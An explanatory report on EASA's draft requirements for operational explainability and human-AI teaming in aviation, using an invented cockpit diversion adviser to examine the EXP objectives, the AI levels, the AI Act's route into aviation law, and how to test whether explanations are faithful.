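# Explaining AI behaviour to pilots and controllers: operational explainability and human-AI teaming requirements in aviation

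## What are these requirements, and which existing rules do they build on?

Aviation authorities are drafting rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that advises pilots and air traffic controllers or shares their work. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and prepares the Union's aviation safety rules, is writing them. Its drafts deal at length with operational explainability and human-AI teaming. Operational explainability means giving the end user (the pilot or controller) understandable, relevant and timely information on how the system reached its result. Human-AI teaming is EASA's name for arrangements in which a person and a system share tasks under the person's oversight.

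Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill on an airliner two hours from its destination, with three airports within reach. A system on the flight deck compares weather, runways, fuel and distance to a hospital, then displays the name of one airport. The crew have a few minutes to decide whether to go there. If the captain can see that the distance to a hospital decided the ranking, and that the weather report used was forty minutes old, she knows what to check. If she sees only the airport's name, she must either trust it or redo the whole comparison herself, in which case the system has saved her no work. This example is invented, but such systems exist. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on demonstrations in Cologne in September 2026 that included a cockpit decision aid.

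Three terms help describe what can go well or badly in those few minutes. Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of what it means and projection of what comes next. The captain has it when she sees the fuel figure, understands that it rules out the farthest airport, and foresees a thunderstorm over the nearest one at the time of landing. Workload is the demand that her tasks make on the attention and effort she has available, and reading an explanation adds to it when she has little to spare. Over-reliance means following a system, or failing to check it, beyond what its reliability warrants. Relying on a system too little can also do harm, and EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, listed both over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties that AI brings.

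The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared range of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. EASA uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions that apply to the whole system. If the developers of the diversion adviser declared an ODD of paved runways longer than 2,000 metres, a recommendation to land on a short gravel strip falls outside it and deserves no weight, however strongly the display presents it.

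### How an authority approves an aircraft system

For a large aeroplane, EASA first agrees with the applicant, the organisation seeking approval, which requirements the design has to meet. Most of them come from CS-25, the certification specifications for large aeroplanes. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance for each requirement, which is a way of showing that the design meets it, such as a calculation, a bench test or a simulator session with pilots. EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance for many requirements, and an applicant may follow these or argue for something equally good. If a design is too novel for the specifications to cover, EASA writes special conditions for that project.

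The amount of evidence EASA wants depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. A safety assessment classifies possible failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic. Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean around one in a billion flight hours. Software can't be tested for that long, so severity instead determines how rigorous its development process must be, on a scale of development assurance levels from A (the strictest) to E. Air traffic management has a comparable scale of software assurance levels, from 1 down to 4.

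Most of that rigour is tracing. Engineers write requirements for a function of the aircraft, derive system requirements from them, then software requirements, then code. At the strict levels, they must show which requirement each piece of code serves and which test covers each requirement. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

Machine learning disrupts this at the bottom layer. Suppose a requirement forbids the system from recommending an airport whose runway is shorter than the landing distance the aircraft needs. A programmer can write that as a comparison of two numbers, and an auditor can find the line. Now suppose the developers instead train a neural network on thousands of past diversions to rank the airports. The network may well stay within the same limit, but no line of code specifies it. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers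 that training adjusted, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The customary check that testing has exercised every line of code doesn't help much either, because a typical network's code repeats the same few arithmetic operations, and the first test case may run nearly all of them.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) acknowledges that existing development assurance does not fit learning processes. It sets out a parallel discipline called learning assurance. The applicant has to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model is robust and generalises (performs well on data it has not met before). Much of the scrutiny moves from the code to the data, particularly whether they are correct, complete and representative. Issue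 02 presents these requirements as numbered "objectives" and gives "anticipated" means of compliance for some of them.

EASA does not yet fully rely on the new discipline, citing limited operational experience and a lack of means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives. For supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, it will initially reject any application whose learned component needs assurance level A or B in an aircraft, or software level 1 or 2 in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, it will accept only level D, or software level 4.

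Under these ceilings, the diversion adviser project would stop if a bad recommendation could lead directly to an accident, because the safety assessment would put the learned component at level A or B. The applicant would naturally reply that the crew will notice and reject a bad recommendation, so the consequences are milder and a lower level is enough. The strength of that reply depends on how well the crew can spot bad recommendations. An explanation on the display is therefore part of the safety argument, and the applicant ought to have evidence that it helps pilots catch errors.

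Issue 02 treats operational explainability as part of human factors for AI, one of four "building blocks". The other three are a trustworthiness analysis (which includes the safety, security and ethics assessments), AI assurance, and safety risk mitigation. EASA includes risk mitigation because it accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the black box far enough to satisfy every objective. Explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators belong under AI assurance, because those readers want far more detail about the model's internals than a pilot could use.

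### The AI levels

How much a system has to explain depends on what it does with its output, and EASA sorts applications into levels on that basis. Issue 02 defines three levels, each with two sublevels, and the 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 below them. The examples in the table illustrate the definitions and are not EASA rulings on particular products.

| Level | What the system does | Example | Explanation for the end user |
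|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct end-user interaction and no link to a decision | A model that labels archived safety reports by topic | None: no end user interacts with it |
| 1A | Augments what a person perceives or understands | A camera display that outlines the runway on approach | No new guidance |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or an action | The diversion adviser | Specific guidance begins |
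| 2A (cooperation) | Carries out its share of a task under a division fixed in advance | A system that taxis the aircraft along a route the crew approved | Specific guidance |
| 2B (collaboration) | Works towards a common goal with the person and can redivide tasks in real time | A virtual co-pilot that takes over the radio while the captain handles a failure | Specific guidance |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person safeguards it from a distance | A cargo drone under a remote supervisor | A remote end user remains |
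| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | A drone that completes its flight with no one watching | No end user to explain to |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the decision. At Level 1 the person decides and also carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may select and perform actions by itself, while the end user keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable for the operation. The diversion adviser is therefore Level 1B as long as the crew enter the new route themselves. If it is connected to the flight management computer and loads the route unless somebody objects, it becomes a Level 2 system, even though its model and display are unchanged. At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act, which EASA expects to raise questions about accountability that do not arise at the lower levels.

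The right-hand column follows the classification in Issue 02. The need for operational explanation starts at 1B and is gone by 3B, so it does not simply increase with autonomy. At 1A, a person can usually check what the system shows against the world, for example by seeing whether the runway is under the outline. At 1B, the system makes a recommendation without showing the reasons for it, so the person needs an explanation. At 3B, nobody in operation is there to read one, though investigators and engineers still need their own explanations.

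The boundary between 1A and 1B looks like the weak spot. A map that shades one airport green and two amber is not formally a recommendation, but most crews would read it as advice. An applicant who can get such a display classed as 1A avoids the specific explainability guidance, so an application's classification is worth debating before its explanations.

### What the flight-deck rules already require, and the gap in air traffic management

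EASA adds nothing at Level 1A, which makes sense only because flight decks already have a human-factors rule, CS 25.1302. The rule covers the equipment that the crew of a large aeroplane use from their seats. The applicant must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform the tasks it is intended for, using each item alone and in combination with the others.

The rule requires the flight deck to give the crew the controls and information those tasks call for. The information must be clear and unambiguous, with a precision that suits the task, and the crew must be able to access it in a way that fits the urgency, frequency and duration of their work. Where safety depends on it, they must be able to see how their actions have affected the aircraft. The equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and must allow the crew to intervene.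 As far as practicable, the equipment must also let pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected from people acting in good faith, except for slips in hand-flying skill. The accompanying AMC 25.1302 describes the evaluations applicants use to demonstrate compliance.

These requirements already rule out some designs for the diversion adviser. A ranking that takes three menus to reach would not meet the urgency requirement, and one that flips between two airports every few seconds would be hard to call "predictable and unambiguous". CS 25.1302 arguably even requires explanations, because if the crew's task is to judge a recommendation, the grounds for it are information the task requires. But the rule doesn't mention grounds or reasons, and it was developed around equipment whose designers had written down its logic and could describe it in a manual. A pilot who knows the logic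 of an autopilot mode can predict what it will do next. A learned ranking may have no such description, and the explainability objectives of Issue 02 have to fill that gap.

EASA acknowledges in the concept paper that no rule in air traffic management imposes human factors requirements on the design of equipment, so a controller's workstation has no counterpart to CS 25.1302. Objectives on explanation and teaming would extend an existing obligation for cockpit equipment, which has an established way of showing compliance, but would be the first obligation of their kind for control centre equipment. A company selling a conflict adviser that tells a controller to turn one of two converging aircraft would therefore have much less precedent to follow than a cockpit supplier.

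The rulemaking may close this gap. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists the regulations on air traffic services and on ground equipment among those the agency intends to amend. But this doesn't settle what the amendments will contain, and a requirement that covered only AI-based equipment would leave conventional workstations unchanged.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

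The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies across industries and imposes its heaviest obligations for "high-risk" systems. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for these systems on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

Two articles in that section bear directly on pilots and controllers. Article 13 requires instructions for use and enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, which in aviation will mostly be the airline or the air navigation service provider. Article 14 concerns pilots and controllers more directly. It requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities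 and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and intervene or stop the system. Much of this reads like a general version of what EASA asks for under human factors.

Neither article applies to an aircraft system directly. For civil aviation and other sectors that already have their own approval regimes, the Act works by amending the sector's law. Article 108 amends several provisions of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the "Basic Regulation" of European aviation safety, to require the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it adopts detailed acts concerning AI systems that are safety components. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) lists the fields concerned as airworthiness, air traffic management and air navigation services, and unmanned aircraft. It describes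 the same mechanism in the draft Act, where the article was numbered 81.

"Take into account" is looser than "apply". It leaves EASA and the Commission to translate Articles 13 and 14 into aviation terms, and presumably to decide whether an existing aviation rule is already sufficient. An applicant with a diversion adviser will have to meet aviation requirements written with Article 14 in mind, and will never file a separate Article 14 case.

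EASA has split the translation into four subtasks, all starting from Issue 02. The first produces a generic set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and the second produces the accompanying means of compliance and guidance. The third adapts the rules of the domains that Article 108 covers, and the fourth adapts the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes.

The European Commission also proposed changing the Act's timetable by tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. It cited delays in designating authorities and a lack of harmonised standards.

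A later start affects aviation indirectly, because the high-risk duties would apply to aircraft systems only through an aviation rule. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) sets the more relevant timetable, with a decision on the generic specifications and Commission rules for the Article 108 domains both planned for 2027. If those dates slip, a postponement of the high-risk rules would still give EASA some extra time.

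### Which texts exist, and which of them bind anyone

The planned dates have already begun to slip. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned to issue a second notice of proposed amendment (NPA, its formal consultation draft) in 2026 to carry the generic framework into the rules of each aviation domain. The safety plan scheduled that consultation for the first quarter, but on 10 September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet issued the second notice or responded to the comments on the first.

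| Text | Date | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 01, on Level 1 | December 2021 | Issue 02 has replaced it |
| Concept Paper Issue 02, on Levels 1 and 2 | March 2024 | Latest final issue |
| NPA 2025-07, generic specifications on AI trustworthiness | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026; still a proposal |
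| Second NPA, rules for each domain | Due in early 2026 | Still to come |
| EASA decision on the generic specifications | Due in 2027 | Still ahead |

Proposed Issue 03 extends the framework to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules). EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned in the roadmap. NPA 2025-07 instead proposes specifications. EASA presents it as the aviation response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act and expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

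None of the texts in the table binds an applicant by itself. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance and that following it does not guarantee an approval. An NPA is a draft. The generic specifications will have a modest legal rank even after a decision in 2027, because EASA adopts such material on its own authority. The safety plan provides for no Commission act on them, but it does for the domain rules, which will be law in the ordinary sense.

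Today's binding rules are in the older body of aviation law, which consists of the Basic Regulation (now including the Article 108 clauses) and the Commission's regulations on airworthiness, operations, licensing and air traffic services. CS 25.1302 is also formally only a specification, but it binds an applicant once it is part of the certification basis, the agreed list of requirements for a given aircraft.

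The concept papers can apply to an applicant in a similar way. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that documents settling certification questions for a single project may refer to the material, and in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two papers (the second then still a draft) through special conditions. A company that sought approval for the diversion adviser this autumn would have to satisfy CS 25.1302 in full, but it would have to provide an explanation, in the sense of Issue 02, only to the extent that EASA's conditions for that project required one.

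## What must a system explain, when, and in how much detail?

If EASA's conditions for a project require an explanation, the applicant has to decide what goes into it. EASA covers this in seven objectives of Issue 02 (EXP-10 to EXP-16), all of which concern the person who uses the system at work.

### Explanations for users and explanations for engineers

Operational explanations serve the people who use the system, in the air or on the ground: flight crews, air traffic controllers, control-room supervisors and maintenance engineers. Development and post-operations explanations serve design engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Under EXP-01 and EXP-02, the applicant lists these people, their roles and their expertise, then works out what each group needs to understand. At a minimum, EASA wants these explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal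 bias left over from training, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviours.

Most of that requires looking at the model as a whole. An engineer who suspects that the diversion adviser avoids airports where few crews have landed before has to study thousands of rankings to find out. The captain wants to know whether the one ranking in front of her is right today. EASA therefore aims explanations of the whole model at people in development and post-operations. It considers explanations of single outputs potentially useful to everyone, since they can be simple enough for people who know nothing about machine learning.

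*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) identifies three kinds of explanation in EASA's approach and treats post-operation explanations, used for governance and maintenance, as a separate kind. Issue 02 groups them with development explanations. For a designer, the practical difference between the kinds is whether the reader has a task to finish while reading the explanation.

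EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every AI level, and how much it demands for them depends mainly on how critical the system is. For end users, the demands depend on the AI level. For example, a Level 1B advisory system whose mistakes could do little harm would still need to give pilots reasons, while its engineers might need only a much lighter analysis.

The same technique can serve both audiences. For example, local approximation, which EASA mentions, fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour around a single case. For one diversion, it might produce sixty numbers, each showing how strongly one input moved Birch (an invented airport) up or down the ranking. An engineer would read all sixty, but the captain may need only the largest, converted into minutes or metres.

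*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) names the stages of that conversion. Algorithm researchers work on the first, model explainability. Explanations then turn their results into text, images or speech, and the explainable interface adapts those to a particular task. An applicant with an excellent technique for the first stage still has to meet most of EXP-10 to EXP-16.

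### Which outputs need an explanation, and in what form

Under EXP-10, the applicant should characterise the need for explanation separately for each output relevant to the user's tasks. The diversion adviser has at least four such outputs: the recommended airport, the order of the others, the estimated fuel on landing, and a notice that the recommendation has changed. The fuel estimate needs little explanation if the crew can compare it with the flight management computer's figure. The recommended airport needs the most explanation. The change notice needs a separate explanation, because the captain can't learn from a list of the new airport's merits that a new weather report caused the switch.

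If an applicant explains only individual outputs, the options the system excluded may go unexplained. Suppose the display omits a fourth airport, nearer than the other three, because the database lists its runway as closed. EXP-10 doesn't clearly require the applicant to explain this omission, because it isn't an output. Yet a captain may well ask first why the nearest airport is missing. A careful applicant would treat exclusions as outputs too, which the wording of EXP-10 allows.

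EXP-11 requires explanations to be presented in a clear and unambiguous form. In the anticipated means of compliance, EASA expects the user to perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of her task, and be better able to carry out her intended action. "Birch: 45 min" would fail because the figure could mean flying time or time to hospital. "45 min to hospital (35 flying, 10 by road)" removes the ambiguity but makes the line longer.

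### What makes an explanation relevant

Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. Researchers on Project Bluebird, which develops software agents that propose clearances to air traffic controllers, arrived at nearly the same test. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) says that controllers must be able to judge whether a suggested clearance is appropriate in the current context. Relevance therefore depends on what the user has to check, so a true fact about the model is irrelevant if a crew couldn't use it to decide whether to accept a suggested airport.

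EASA suggests six kinds of content that an explanation might include:

- **The goal:** what the action or decision is meant to achieve.
- **Training context:** the assumptions and circumstances behind the system's training.
- **The usual way of reasoning:** the logic in this case, or the steps taken and the weight of each factor.
- **Contextual elements:** which features of the situation the system selected and analysed.
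- **Strategic aspects:** any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk.
- **Sources:** where the data came from. EASA's example is two pilots who need to know that they are using the same source of weather information, because sources can differ in their values and reliability.

Now let the adviser recommend a diversion in cruise. The passenger is ill but stable, the crew have twenty minutes before they need to turn, and the workload is low. Three invented airports, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are within reach. An explanation with all six kinds of content might read:

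> The system recommends Birch because it offers the shortest time to hospital treatment within landing limits. Reaching hospital would take 45 minutes via Birch (35 flying, 10 by road), 65 via Alder (25 flying, 40 by road) and 70 via Cedar (55 flying, 15 by road). The system also considered possible thunderstorms near Alder and the runway length at Birch, which is 2,600 m when the aircraft needs 1,900 m to land. Birch costs the airline more than Alder, but the system gave time to treatment more weight than cost. The Birch weather comes from the airport's report, which is 40 minutes old, and the hospital list comes from the airline's database, updated in March. The system was trained on this fleet's past diversions, few of which went to Birch.

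The captain can act on most of this explanation. She can request a newer weather report, ask someone on the ground whether the hospital still takes emergencies, and notice that the system rejected Alder because of the road journey, which an ambulance helicopter would shorten. She could not have done any of this if the display had shown only the recommendation and a statement that the system had weighed many factors.

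Nearly all of EASA's six kinds of content help explain why a system is doing something, but none requires the expected outcome. The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, published by Chen and colleagues in 2014, has separate levels for what a system is doing, why it is doing it and what it predicts will happen. These three levels correspond to perception, understanding and projection in a person's situation awareness. An applicant could cover EASA's whole list without showing the weather forecast for Birch at the time of landing or the fuel that will remain. This is a serious omission for a diversion, because the aircraft won't land for another thirty-five minutes and the weather may change by then.

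Issue 02 partly covers projection through its teaming objectives, which include giving the outcomes of alternative plans and, in abnormal situations, the anticipated operational consequences. But EASA wrote those objectives for collaboration (Level 2B), and the diversion adviser is Level 1B. An applicant would still do well to add the third level of Chen and colleagues' model.

Some designs already show a plan and its context together. Falcon, one of the Project Bluebird agents, finds clearances by optimisation. In its display, illustrated in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, coloured circles mark the relevant aircraft and magenta lines show the agent's plan for the chosen aircraft, beside a time-ordered list of clearances. A controller can see which traffic affects the clearance and where the aircraft would go. The display doesn't by itself show why the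 optimiser selected this route over another safe one, so it covers the first and third levels better than the second.

EXP-12 sets no threshold for "relevant" or "clear". Its anticipated means of compliance restates the objective and then offers the six kinds of content as an example of what an explanation could contain. If two applicants each planted wrong recommendations in a simulator session, six in ten pilots might reject them in the first session and nine in ten in the second. Both applicants could claim that pilots can use the explanation to assess the recommendation, and EXP-12 contains no minimum figure that EASA could use to refuse the first.

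CS 25.1302 also sets no numerical threshold for "clear and unambiguous", and certification relies on qualified pilots trying the equipment. Pilots often reveal a confusing display in these sessions by hesitating or pressing the wrong button. But an explanation that persuades them to accept a wrong airport may produce a smooth session and high ratings. EXP-12 therefore has a greater need than EXP-11 for a measure of how many system errors pilots catch, and the applicant will have to propose one.

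### How much detail, and who gets less of it

EXP-13 deals with the "level of abstraction", EASA's term for how detailed an explanation is. The applicant sets this level according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust that users place in the system. EASA warns that a long explanation takes attention to process and can slow the interaction in a critical situation, while a very terse one may leave the user without enough understanding.

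Suppose the passenger suddenly gets worse as the aircraft nears the last point from which it can descend directly to Birch. The recommendation and all the figures are the same as before, but the crew have three minutes. A suitable explanation might now be:

> **Recommended: Birch.** 45 min to hospital (Alder 65). Birch weather 40 min old: check. Turn within 3 min.

| Content | With three minutes | Reason |
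|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cut | The crew started a medical diversion and know its purpose |
| Training context | Cut | Pilots should have learned it before the flight |
| Usual reasoning | Kept as one factor and one alternative | It allows a quick check against the obvious rival, the nearest airport |
| Contextual elements | Runway margin and storm risk cut | Birch has 700 m to spare, and the storm concerns an airport that already ranks lower |
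| Trade-off | Cut | Cost would not change the crew's choice now |
| Sources | Only the age of the weather report kept | The crew can still act on it by calling Birch |
| Deadline | Added | It tells the crew how long they have for checking |

Each cut rests on an assumption that may be wrong. If Birch had only 50 metres of runway to spare, the short version should include the margin and could omit the road distance. A fixed template for urgent situations is therefore risky. Designers need rules that keep an item on the display when its value is close to a limit, its source is old, or the model was trained on few similar cases. EASA partly addresses this by asking, separately from the six kinds of content, that the system compute a level of confidence in its outputs, to be included in explanations as needed. A low confidence level should appear even in the one-line version.

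EASA lets the level of detail vary but does not rank the kinds of content. A designer using the model of Chen and colleagues would at least notice when a cut removes one of the three levels completely. The short explanation above covers what the system recommends and one reason for it, but hardly anything about what will happen after the turn. Adding "Land 15:10, crosswind 20 knots" might be worth the extra words.

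#### Expertise

EASA assumes that a novice may need detailed information and that an experienced user has different needs, and its means of compliance suggests that the experienced user needs less. Kong and colleagues place pilots among technically adept users who want in-depth information specific to their field, whereas the public wants simple explanations. These views can be reconciled, because Kong and colleagues compare pilots with the public and EASA compares pilots with one another. Even so, an experienced captain may not need to be told what a crosswind means but may still want the raw weather report, which a novice would not know how to use. Because expertise changes which details are worth showing, a control that only changes the length of an explanation can't fully adapt it to the user.

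#### Trust

The trust factor is the most troubling part of EXP-13. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, whereas a user with low trust might request more detail in order to build trust and accept the decision. This is a plausible description of what users want, but using it to decide what they get can leave those most likely to over-rely on the system without the detail they need to check its decisions.

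When a system shows less detail to users who trust it, they discover fewer errors and trust it more, whether or not it has earned that trust. Suppose a captain has followed the adviser thirty times without trouble. Because her trust is high, the display no longer shows the age of the weather report. The next time, the report is three hours old and Birch is in fog. A sceptical colleague who sees the longer explanation might catch this, but the captain has no cue to check. If nothing bad happens, she trusts the system a little more.

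The clause also fits poorly with EXP-12, under which an explanation should help the user judge a decision, and a good one will sometimes lead her to reject it. EASA recognises elsewhere in Issue 02 that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also wrote that assurance effort should grow with the degree of reliance on the system. If heavier reliance calls for more evidence before approval, it is odd that EXP-13 treats greater trust as a reason to show less evidence on the display.

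The clause has some merit. Pilots have little attention to spare, and a crew who know from long experience that the adviser handles short diversions well may be right to skip the details. Pilots also ignore text they find useless, so displaying a long explanation doesn't guarantee that they will check the advice. "General trust" could also mean the trust typical of trained users, which the applicant assesses once during design, rather than a running estimate for each captain. Assessing trust during design is much safer, because EASA can examine the chosen level of detail before approval.

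Under either reading, the applicant could set a minimum explanation that stays the same however much the user trusts the system. It would include the deciding factor, the strongest alternative, and any warning about old data or low confidence. EXP-19, which requires the system to inform users about unsafe operating conditions, would cover part of that minimum, but it might not cover a warning that a report is merely getting old.

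#### Customisation

Under EXP-14, users can adjust the level of abstraction if the system offers that option, but the applicant doesn't have to build it. EASA describes three ways to set the level: the designer can set a default, the user can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt to the context within limits fixed at design. With the diversion adviser, a captain might choose the full explanation before departure, and the display might switch to the short one when fewer than five minutes remain.

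Every adjustable setting multiplies what the applicant has to test. If the two pilots in a cockpit choose different levels of detail, one may see the age of the weather report while the other doesn't. EASA's example about weather sources shows why this difference matters, so a shared setting for safety-related items seems wiser than a personal one.

### When the explanation should arrive

Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when explanations become available, given the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. The earliest explanations come before the flight, in training. Users learn how the system works, which later helps them interpret its behaviour and supply part of the explanation themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability. The airline can also tell pilots at this stage how it has configured the system. If it has set the adviser to favour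 airports where it has staff, pilots who know this will treat a recommendation of such an airport with suitable caution.

The short version above relies on latent explanation, since the table left out the training context on the assumption that pilots already knew it. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), based on field observation of British air traffic control and interviews with practising and trainee controllers, supports the general idea, concluding that controllers will need training in how agent-based tools behave, including their strengths and weaknesses. It also calls for explanation techniques that let controllers connect this behaviour to the circumstances in which they encounter it, so training alone would not be enough.

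It is useful to give pilots a manual that describes the ranking's logic as well as training. Without the manual, a pilot has to infer the logic from the cases she saw in training, and she could be confident but wrong. Her understanding could also go out of date when the supplier retrains the model, and the applicant would then have to update the pilots' knowledge as well as the software.

During an operation, EASA wants a system to give information before it takes an action whose outcome affects the conduct of the operation. Its example is a system that can lower the landing gear. Extended gear changes the aircraft's performance, so the crew need to know beforehand and have the chance to acknowledge the action or not. Advance notice also avoids startling them and gives them time to react.

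The diversion adviser at Level 1B takes no action of its own, so its explanation should appear with the recommendation, before the crew decide. The Level 2 version loads the new route unless somebody objects, so a pilot needs the explanation early enough to read it, disagree and stop the loading.

While an action is under way, EASA expects information on strategic decisions with long-term effects. The more an item concerns short-term tactics, the more it belongs before the action. In the Level 2 version, "turning left and descending in 60 seconds" should therefore come first, and the consequences for the onward flight can follow while the aircraft is turning.

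EASA gives four examples of when an explanation can come after the action. In a time-critical situation, a real-time explanation may be unnecessary or unhelpful. The applicant may have programmed a later explanation for a justified reason. The user may ask for one, either to complete her understanding or because she had put the system on hold. Or the system may be designed to provide one routinely afterwards, to reinforce trust and update the user's situation awareness.

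The first of these examples fits badly with the rest of the guidance. EXP-13 says that explanations should be concise in time-critical situations and that short-term tactical information should come before the action. In this example, however, urgency is a reason to postpone the explanation. The landing-gear example could fall under either principle if the system were to extend the gear seconds before landing.

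Much of the conflict disappears if the timing of the explanation depends on the AI level. When a Level 2 system has authority to act and any delay is dangerous, explaining afterwards can be reasonable. At Level 1B the human decides, so an explanation that arrives after the decision is too late to help. The exemption should never apply to the diversion adviser, because if the captain has time to accept "Birch", there is time to show her one reason and one warning. EASA doesn't make this distinction explicitly, and an applicant under pressure to simplify the display could cite the exemption.

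EXP-16 requires the system to give an explanation, or more details, when the user asks. Kong and colleagues describe an interface design that does this, with explanations on demand supplementing the core functions, and they advise designers to consider the user's mental load when choosing it. With three minutes to go, the captain could touch the adviser's line to open the full cruise version. She could also return to it after the turn, when she has time to reconsider the runway margin.

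Letting users request more explanation works well against overload but poorly against over-reliance, because a captain who fully trusts the adviser has no reason to ask. The first display should therefore include anything that ought to reduce that trust. This assumes that the reasons shown are the ones that produced the ranking, which EXP-17 on validity addresses separately.

### What the newer drafts change

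The numbering and wording above belong to Issue 02. EASA's announcements of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 cover only purpose and scope. They don't identify any of EXP-10 to EXP-16 as kept, merged or dropped, so an applicant can't tell from them whether a particular clause remains.

Explanation remains part of the framework. EASA's 2026 conference paper lists transparency and explainability as a separate theme from human factors, whereas Issue 02 places operational explainability within human factors. The theme covers what users, organisations and authorities need to know about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, and the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The description doesn't mention the user's trust as a factor, but a one-line summary is too little to show that EASA has dropped the trust clause in EXP-13.

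Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that the agency was rearranging the ethics objectives, moving interaction with AI to the explainability group and over-reliance to human factors. If the final specifications follow that plan, an applicant who wants to show less detail to users who trust the system will also have to defend that choice under a human-factors requirement about over-reliance.

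## How can anyone know that an explanation is true to the system?

A captain who reads "45 min to hospital" beside Birch will assume that the system ranked Birch first because of the journey time. Objective EXP-17 is meant to protect her if that assumption is wrong. It requires the applicant to ensure "the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's tasks, but it doesn't define what makes an explanation valid. EASA offers anticipated means of compliance for every objective from EXP-11 to EXP-16 but none for EXP-17.

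Suppose the network learned from past diversions that crews tend to choose airports where the airline has its own staff, and that Birch ranks first for this reason. Separate software then searches the flight's data for a point in Birch's favour and displays the hospital time. Everything on the display is true, and the recommendation may be right. But if the hospital near Birch closes its emergency department next month, the ranking won't change, and the software will pick another point in Birch's favour.

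Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually drove the output. The hospital line is persuasive but not faithful. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) adopts separate principles that an explanation should be meaningful to its audience and that it should represent how the algorithm produced the output. A pilot in her seat can judge whether an explanation is meaningful but not whether it represents the algorithm, so her approval is no evidence for EXP-17.

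Experienced users may even supply the missing reasons themselves. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how controllers use their shared professional understanding to make sense of an agent's behaviour. That may work well for Hawk, a rule-based agent from the same project. With Falcon, the optimiser, a controller may wrongly assume that the reason for a clearance is the one a colleague would have had.

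The evidence for EXP-17 has to come from experiments on the system. The simplest is to change the factor the explanation names and run the model again. If the hospital time for Birch is changed from 45 to 90 minutes and Birch keeps its score, the explanation was false. An applicant could repeat this on a thousand recorded cases and report how often the named factor mattered. However, EXP-17 gives no figure to compare the result with. How well such experiments work depends on how the explanation was produced.

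### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known way of calculating these shares comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For the diversion adviser, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the score that the network gives to Birch. The share of input *i* is

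$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, and *S* runs through every subset that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the average score when the network receives the true values of the inputs in *S* and typical values for all the others. The square bracket gives what input *i* adds to that score once the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction in front weights the subsets so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

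In an example with just two inputs, hospital time and weather, Birch scores 40 when both have typical values. Using the true hospital time alone raises the score to 60, using the true weather alone raises it to 50, and using both raises it to 90. Hospital time adds 20 points if it is entered before the weather and 40 if it is entered after, so its share is the average, 30. The weather adds 10 points if it is entered first and 30 if it is entered second, so its share is 20. The shares add up to 50, the difference between 40 and 90.

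The shares always add up exactly, but this doesn't prove that the explanation is right, because they depend on what the engineers chose as typical. Suppose the engineers take typical weather from winter flights only. The score with nothing known drops to 25, and the score with only the hospital time known drops to 45, while the other two scores stay the same. Hospital time still gets 30 points, but the weather now gets 35 and becomes the main reason. The captain would read a different explanation even though neither the network nor the flight has changed.

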